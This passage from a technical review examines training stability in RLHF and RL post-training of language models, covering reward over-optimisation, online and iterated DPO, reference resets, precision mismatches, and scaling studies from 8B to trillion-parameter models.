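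The one sign of trouble at 70B came when Lambert and colleagues tried a higher learning rate. The KL divergence could explode early in training, and the average score dropped noticeably. At $10^{-7}$, the KL divergence stayed well below 1 for the whole run. They do not report the higher rate, so it is unclear whether the 8B model would have tolerated it.

Ai2 also suggested trying larger value models or GRPO. In February 2025 it released an 8B model trained with GRPO. According to Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*, this model did better than the PPO version on almost all evaluations.

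### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Neither Meta nor Ai2 could afford to repeat a 405B model's training to test a different way of passing data or parameters from one round to the next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared such methods in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a policy with 410 million parameters. They kept the policy small partly because Gao and colleagues had found that policy size did not change the shape of the over-optimisation curve. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters.

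In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The gold model labelled the pairs, a new proxy learned from them, and PPO optimised the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues varied what each round inherited:

- The proxy learned from the latest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of all rounds with the size held constant.
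- PPO used the latest proxy, or combined the proxies of all rounds.
- The policy started from the original fine-tuned model, from the previous round's policy, or from a point between earlier policies.

They repeated most combinations with eight random seeds, far more than is usual in this field.

After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, this no longer happened with any of the three ways of choosing comparisons when the policy restarted from the original model. Training the proxy on all comparisons gave the highest gold scores, particularly at KL values between 50 and 200. Some over-optimisation remained in every setting, and most methods gained less after the third round.

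Keeping all comparisons probably helps because it provides more training data. In the fourth round, the proxy trained on all comparisons had four times as many as the others. Sampling from all rounds with a constant total did only slightly better than using the latest round alone, so mixing old and new data added little by itself. This supports Meta's decision to train its reward model on all the data it had collected, but it isn't evidence for or against its choice of recent data for DPO.

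The policy's starting point mattered even more for avoiding failure, and restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the last policy, KL divergence built up, entropy fell, and the policy over-optimised again in the second round. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. When comparisons were sampled the same way but each round restarted from the original model, the policy improved every round, so the inherited parameters caused the failure.

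Starting afresh also discards any useful behaviour the policy had learned, which it then has to relearn from the reward model. The experiment's conditions were also more favourable to repeated rounds than those of real preference training. The same gold model labelled every round, so the standard of judgement never changed. It also gave each response a single score, which rules out cycles of preference.

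### Online DPO refreshes the samples but not the judge

A developer can also generate new pairs throughout training instead of in a few rounds. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they copied the latest parameters to the model that writes the responses. They never copied them in *offline* DPO, copied them after every update in *online* DPO, and copied them every 5, 10 or 100 updates in *semi-online* DPO.

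The team trained some models on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and others on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scored the responses. For each user request, they used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for the mathematics models and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o, for the others.

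| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Fresh samples helped a great deal on both tasks. In mathematics, refreshing them more often than every 100 updates had no clear benefit, but on user requests that interval was too long. The team trained on only 1,000 user requests, so 100 updates meant about three passes over the same pairs. The team also used different settings for the two tasks, so the type of reward may not explain the different results.

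Lanchantin and colleagues found that GRPO did not beat DPO when both trained on fresh responses, but they studied only one 8B model. Their result weakens the case that the loss alone explains why Meta preferred DPO or why others preferred GRPO.

Online DPO does not update the reward model, whereas Meta's rounds used new responses and new human comparisons. In the runs on user requests, responses grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The team therefore chose checkpoints using a length-corrected score, which avoids the worst checkpoints but does not correct the reward model. The same training reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

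This may help explain why online DPO failed for Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues used it for mathematics with a reward model as judge, starting from a model already trained with DPO. GSM8K scores barely improved, if at all, and MATH scores fell. Lanchantin and colleagues used a program to check answers and did not have this problem. The Tülu team did not pursue online DPO far, but it got better results from ordinary DPO when some pairs contained a response from its own fine-tuned model.

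The order of training stages also matters. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their mathematics model on user requests, its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 58.7% to 33.3%. Training in the opposite order gave 54.7% on MATH-500 and an AlpacaEval win rate of 71.9%, while training on both at once gave 57.3% and a win rate of 65.6%. A later round can therefore undo an earlier one even when training does not collapse, unless its data still cover the earlier task.

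### Sudden divergence and Adam's epsilon

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly. Increasing *epsilon*, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. For a steady gradient $g$, Adam changes a parameter by roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With an epsilon of $10^{-8}$, a gradient of 0.01 and one of 0.000001 both give almost the full step. With an epsilon of $10^{-4}$, the first still does, but the second gives only 1% of it.

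Once the policy has fitted most pairs and DPO's gradients are small, a tiny epsilon lets the optimiser keep taking large steps in directions that are mostly noise. The team suggests this may explain the improvement. A larger epsilon slows learning, which a higher learning rate can offset, so developers must tune the two settings together.

The extra likelihood term from Llama 3 did not help in these runs. The log-probabilities of preferred responses hardly fell, so there was little to correct. Meta's preference pairs came from several models, which may have made displacement more likely, but neither team tested this explanation. The term also does not address a separate problem with online training. In mathematics, entropy fell sharply in every run with refreshed samples, and an entropy bonus did not reliably keep it stable.

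### When to reset the reference policy

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by returning to the original model, but in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short responses when they kept the original reference. Validation reward fell as the responses got shorter. Updating the reference along with the generating model reduced the risk of collapse, while faster training increased it.

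The two results are compatible, because Wolf and colleagues also reset the policy. In the online runs, the policy kept changing while the reference stayed fixed. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair has a weight of only 0.007 in the DPO update if the preferred response's log-ratio is already 50 higher than the rejected one's, and 0.993 if it is 50 lower. A fixed reference can thus give new pairs very unequal weights because of much earlier changes to the policy. When the reference equals the current policy, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5.

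*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations* similarly argues for updating the reference model after each stage, because a reference far from the current model can cause large penalties or vanishing gradients. But updating the reference removes the limit on total distance from the original model, so developers who do this should also measure the KL divergence from the original.

Restarting both the policy and the reference avoids unequal weights and inherited parameters. This suits training in a few long rounds, as with Llama 3, but is impractical for online DPO because it would discard training progress every few updates.

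### Averaging models

Meta also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings, at the reward-model, supervised and DPO stages. Like a reward-model ensemble, averaging can reduce errors that differ between runs but not errors that all runs share. The paper does not report how much the averaging improved the 405B model.

Wolf and colleagues tested combining proxies from different rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their parameters or their scores did about as well as using the latest proxy alone. Combining helped more with 160-million-parameter proxies. Using the average or the lowest of their scores brought the fourth round close to the result from training one proxy on all comparisons. Combining scores requires running every proxy during PPO, whereas averaging parameters leaves only one model to run.

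They also averaged policies. Their interpolation sets the next round's starting point to

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

where the symbols stand for the models' parameters and $\eta$ is now the share of the last round's change that the policy keeps. At $\eta = 1$, training simply continues from the last policy. Interpolation improved the average gold score steadily over the rounds and worked better with the larger proxy, but it never fully caught up with a fresh start. *TPMM-DPO* likewise proposes merging models to counter unstable references in iterative DPO.

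Averaging did not fix the runs that had already over-optimised severely, so a developer who wants to carry a policy's parameters into the next round has to stop each round before over-optimisation becomes severe.

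## The same method at several model sizes

Meta's 405B run and another group's 8B run differ in data, loss and learning rate as well as size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. A better test is to train several sizes from one model family with the same method. Even then, other things usually change with size, such as how well the model performs before this training begins.

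### DPO on three Pythia models

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation on Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which share a design and pretraining data. They trained each size with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, over the same range of $\beta$.

At the same $\beta$, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did. It also won fewer comparisons and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and it hardly over-optimised at all with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever wider one.

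Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised about equally. The two results are compatible because DPO has no separate reward model, so a larger DPO policy is also a larger implicit reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models delayed the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO to the win rates. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence. The data therefore show that the win rate rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but they don't establish that this formula is the right one.

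To test how far the models relied on length, the team fitted a straight line to each model's responses to new prompts:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \text{error}$$

Length explained much more of the variation in the 1B model than in the two larger ones, and it explained more at every size when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features such as length, which can mislead it on unfamiliar text. Part of the fit is mechanical, because the left side is a sum over tokens and longer responses add more terms. The difference between sizes is therefore more informative than any single value. The 2.8B model still over-optimised when the team added a term to the loss to counteract the effect of length, so length was not the only problem.

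### Dense models trained with GRPO and PPO

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered the widest range of sizes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, repeating each configuration three times. The share of held-out problems that a model got wrong, $L$, fell with training compute $C$ roughly as

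$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $k$ measures how fast the model learns. Larger models learned faster, but with diminishing returns. A model with $N_0$ parameters has half the maximum $k$, and one ten times as large has 91% of it. The team fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict $k$ for the 72B model, with a close match. Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all trained with identical GRPO settings, followed the same kind of curve.

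A run that collapsed would not stay on such a curve, so these results are good evidence that dense models of up to 72 billion parameters can train as regularly as small ones. However, the difficulty of the task varied with model size. Larger models started with higher accuracy, and the problems were ordered by their difficulty for a 7B model. The larger models also got worse at logic puzzles, which were not in the training data, and a developer who measured only mathematics would have missed this.

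In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to search databases of flights, hotels and restaurants, then write an itinerary that has to meet a traveller's constraints. All three sizes used GRPO with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. The 7B model learned faster and more smoothly, while the 1.5B model's success rate fluctuated during training.

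| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes of supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Success before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Chance that all eight responses to a request fail | 56% | 35% | 17% |
| Success after training with an all-or-nothing reward | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |

The third row is calculated from the second, assuming all requests are equally hard. With an all-or-nothing reward, a group of eight failures contributes nothing to the update. Early in training, the 1.5B model would therefore have learned from fewer than half of its requests and the 7B model from more than four fifths, which makes the smaller model's updates noisier. But the 7B model also trained more smoothly with rewards that gave partial credit, where ties are rarer, so this can only be part of the explanation.

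The difficulty of the training requests also mattered at a fixed model size. The 3B model succeeded on 49.9% of test requests after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but on only 25.9% after training on hard ones alone. Some of the benefit of size in this study may come from the task being easier for the larger models.

Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, used PPO on five small models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, importance ratios exceeded one million during the first optimisation steps with the 16-bit format BF16. Switching the whole PPO loop to 32-bit arithmetic solved the problem.

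Haque and colleagues attribute the large ratio to subtracting two similar log-probabilities that BF16 stores imprecisely. Rounding a single token's log-probabilities cannot alone produce a ratio that large. Near −20, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding both log-probabilities changes the ratio by at most about 13%, whereas a ratio of one million requires an error of 13.8 in their difference. Either larger errors must have built up inside the network, or the policy itself had changed substantially. Their ratio also compares the policy with the original fine-tuned model instead of the policy that generated the responses, so it can grow as the policy learns.

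Haque and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for all 15 combinations of model and dataset. They skipped any mini-batch with an average ratio above 5 and restored the previous parameters whenever an invalid number appeared. All 15 runs were stable with these protections. They conclude that PPO's success at this scale depends on a fluent starting model and an informative reward rather than on the number of parameters. Fluency did not depend on size alone. On Wikipedia text, SmolLM2-135M had a perplexity of 24.4, while Pythia-410M, which is three times as large, had 25.4. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the two models split text into tokens differently.

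### ScaleRL and cut-off responses

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a training method that stays stable in long runs. They ran most of the tests on a dense 8B model. They then used the resulting method, ScaleRL, to train Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. ScaleRL uses the CISPO loss, computes the network's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic and interrupts overlong reasoning with a phrase that prompts the model to answer.

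With batches of 768 responses, training typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses reached the length limit and were cut off. Performance then fell and did not recover without intervention. With ScaleRL, cut-offs in the 8B model stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. In Scout, they stayed below 2% throughout and below 1% for over 90% of the steps. Khatri and colleagues think larger models are better at controlling response length and at stopping when interrupted.

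They link the instability to a smaller effective batch, because cut-off responses are left out of the update. That reduction seems too small to explain the instability. Losing 15% of 768 responses leaves 653, yet a ScaleRL run with batches of only 512 also trained well. Cut-offs may instead destabilize training through the kind of bias that the EasyPPO team derived, or they may be a symptom of response lengths that were already growing out of control.

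Several runs with GSPO diverged midway. The 8B model recovered when Khatri and colleagues restarted it from an earlier checkpoint, but Scout became unstable again despite repeated restarts. They looked for a bug and found none. The Qwen team had reported that runs with GRPO also failed to recover after restarts, and had developed GSPO to prevent this.

The results for CISPO also conflict with earlier ones. It collapsed in the DPPO and CPPO experiments on a 30B mixture-of-experts model, but it trained Scout for 7,100 steps without trouble. Scout's 32-bit final layer may be one reason. When Khatri and colleagues added such a layer to a method similar to GRPO, the 8B model's predicted final pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the complete ScaleRL method made little difference to the 8B model but hurt Scout. This is some evidence that the larger model needed more precise arithmetic,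 though Scout is also sparse, unlike the 8B model.

### Ring-1T and IcePop

Ring-1T is a mixture-of-experts model with one trillion parameters, about 50 billion of which are active for each token. In *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the Ling Team at Inclusion AI reports that GRPO became unstable as training progressed. The gradient norm and the gap between the training and inference engines both rose quickly.

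The team argues that this gap compounds. If $\delta_t$ is the KL divergence between the inference engine's policy and the training engine's at step $t$, their theorem states that under certain conditions

$$\delta_{t+1} \ge \Big(1 + \frac{\eta}{2}\mu\Big)\,\delta_t$$

where $\mu$ is the step size and $\eta$ a positive constant. If each step increased the gap by 1%, it would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and 145 times as large after 500. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so the theorem explains how a mismatch can grow but not why it would grow faster in a larger model. Its conditions also cannot hold in every run, because Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch stay limited in stable ones.

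The remedy, *IcePop*, compares the two engines' probabilities for each token under the old policy and multiplies the token's ordinary GRPO term by

$$\mathcal{M}(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } 0.5 \le k \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ \theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ \theta_{\text{old}})}$$

Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.1. If the training engine gives it 0.3, IcePop gives the token a weight of 3. If the training engine gives it 0.04 or 0.6, IcePop leaves the token out of the update. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) with a cap of 2 would keep the token in all three cases, with weights of 2, 0.4 and 2. IcePop's upper limit affects only tokens to which the inference engine gave a probability below 0.2, because no probability can exceed 1.

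The lower limit may not always help. Yu and colleagues found that truncating small ratios as well as large ones reduced accuracy on held-out problems. This is only indirect evidence about IcePop, because truncation normally raises a small ratio to the limit, while IcePop discards the token.

The Ling Team compared IcePop with TIS and plain GRPO on Ring-mini-2.0, which has 16.8 billion parameters, 0.75 billion of them active. IcePop raised the score on the AIME 2025 competition problems by more than 14% from a starting score of 63%, and stayed ahead of TIS. In Ring-1T, the gradient norm and the mismatch stabilised after the team introduced IcePop. The team acknowledges that numerical differences remain and could still cause instability.

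These results show that IcePop helped, but the team did not train a smaller model under the same conditions, so they don't show that a trillion parameters made the problem worse. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) addresses size more directly. It reports that in mixture-of-experts models trained in BF16 with 8-bit generation, the mismatch grew more severe as the models got larger. Using 8-bit arithmetic for both training and generation removed the part of the mismatch caused by the different formats and made training more stable.

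However, mismatch figures from different teams are hard to compare. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to work in a computer terminal, uses the average absolute log-ratio per token as a measure of stability. According to the report, dividing the total by the number of micro-batches instead of the number of tokens can inflate the figure a thousandfold. The measure also includes one update of staleness, so it is not zero even when the engines' outputs match exactly.

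### Length, batches, sparsity and precision

Training of Khatri and colleagues' 8B model remained stable when they raised the limit for generated text from about 14,000 tokens to more than 32,000, which suggests that long responses alone are not enough to destabilise training. The share of responses cut off briefly reached 4% and then fell below 2%. The model learned more slowly, but its predicted final pass rate rose from 0.61 to 0.645.

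Ring-1T's responses could be twice as long, up to 65,536 tokens, and the Ling Team believes that long reasoning amplified the mismatch. *Every Step Evolves* lists plain GRPO as the method for a later stage with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The stages also differed in tasks and batch size, so this only hints that length mattered. Long responses seem to be a risk to stability mainly when they accumulate mismatch or run into the limit, and developers can address both problems without shortening the responses.

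Large batches helped stability in ScaleRL. Khatri and colleagues' longest run, at 100,000 GPU-hours, used a batch size of 2,048 and remained stable even when the share of responses cut off approached 7%. The Qwen team worried that the later updates on a large batch would be stale. In the ScaleRL tests, training worked equally well whether the trainer could get four or eight updates ahead of the model that generated the responses, but Jin and colleagues' GRPO runs lost much of their accuracy with 16 updates per batch. How much staleness a run tolerates appears to depend on the method, but none of these experiments measured whether larger models tolerate less.

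The evidence that sparsity causes instability is stronger than the evidence that size does. Dense models with up to 72 billion parameters followed smooth curves, whereas GRPO collapsed in several 30B mixture-of-experts runs and even in a mixture-of-experts model with 385 million parameters. Sparsity can therefore cause instability even in small models. The LMSYS result suggests that the instability worsens as sparse models get larger, at least when the two engines use different number formats.

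Low precision causes instability at almost every model size. It affected the models with under 200 million parameters and, in the VeXact experiments, the dense Qwen3-1.7B. The problem may be worse in larger models because generating text with them takes more compute, which gives developers a stronger reason to use 8-bit arithmetic.

No one has tested whether undersized value models cause the instability. GRPO, CISPO and IcePop have no value model, and Haque and colleagues did not vary the value model's size separately from the policy's. OpenAI and Ai2 both trained very large policies with much smaller value models, and both runs worked. Finding out whether a larger value model would have made training more stable would require training the same policy with value models of different sizes.

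### What a few large runs can reveal

Large runs are expensive, so researchers can do fewer of them, which limits both tuning and the evidence about stability. If a method collapses in 30% of runs, three runs will still all succeed about 34% of the time. A single run of a trillion-parameter model, whether it succeeds or collapses, therefore cannot show how reliable the method is at that size.

Short tests can also miss failures that appear late. Khatri and colleagues' baseline became unstable only after about 3,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two days on the 80 GPUs used for a run, so a one-day test would have missed it. A better clip range delayed the instability to about 5,000 GPU-hours, the 32-bit final layer to 6,000 and CISPO to 7,000.

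To predict the outcome of a long run from its beginning, Khatri and colleagues fit the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the initial pass rate and $A$ is the final level. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. They fitted Scout's first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted its performance up to 45,000 accurately. But the curve can only rise towards $A$, so it cannot predict a collapse. The prediction also came from Scout's own early results, not from the 8B model, so a developer still has to pay for the beginning of every large run.

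### Do settings found on small models transfer?

Some settings have worked unchanged at several model sizes, as in Tan and colleagues' Llama runs. IcePop's limits of 0.5 and 5 worked for both Ring-mini-2.0 and Ring-1T, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Neither team searched for the best values at each size, however, so the best settings may still differ between sizes.

Other choices did not carry over from smaller to larger models. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ARPO, an algorithm that explores more widely than GRPO, had a success rate of 37.5% with the 1.5B model, against 30.1% for GRPO. With the 7B model, GRPO had the higher rate, 62.8% against 58.3%. The reversal may not be due to size alone, because the 7B runs also used a different reward.

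Khatri and colleagues' 8B model did better with an upper clip limit of 0.004 or 0.005 than with the Qwen team's clip range for GSPO, 0.0003 to 0.0004. This is probably because the ratio in their setup included the mismatch between the engines as well as several updates of staleness. The best clip range depends on the training software, so it may not transfer even between models of the same size.

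Learning rates show no consistent pattern with model size. Ring-1T's first stage used $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is the same rate as Wu and colleagues' 1.5B model, four times the rate in Khatri and colleagues' 8B runs, and 20 times Ai2's PPO rate for Tülu 3 405B. Batch size may explain some of these differences, because a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which usually permits a higher learning rate. Ring-1T trained on 3,840 responses per step, compared with 256 for Wu and colleagues' models.

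Pretraining has a more systematic method, *maximal update parameterisation* or μP. In a wider layer, each output depends on more parameters, so the same small change to every parameter can alter the output more. μP adjusts the learning rate, the initial parameters and the scale of certain outputs so that training behaves similarly at every width. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), researchers in the original experiments tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model.

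Even in pretraining, the method may not transfer good settings to a different batch size, training length or architecture. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) extends μP to mixture-of-experts models and reports successful transfer across widths, but the best learning rate still falls as training gets longer. Under the paper's cube-root rule, a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the parameters.

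These results do not establish that learning rates transfer in PPO or DPO. Both methods start from a trained model, so a developer cannot set the initial parameters as μP requires. μP also does not correct errors in the reward or differences between engines, which can destabilise a run even when the learning rate suits the width. None of the size comparisons above is a direct test of transfer, which would require searching for the best learning rate at several sizes, with the same data and software, and continuing each run long enough for late failures to appear.
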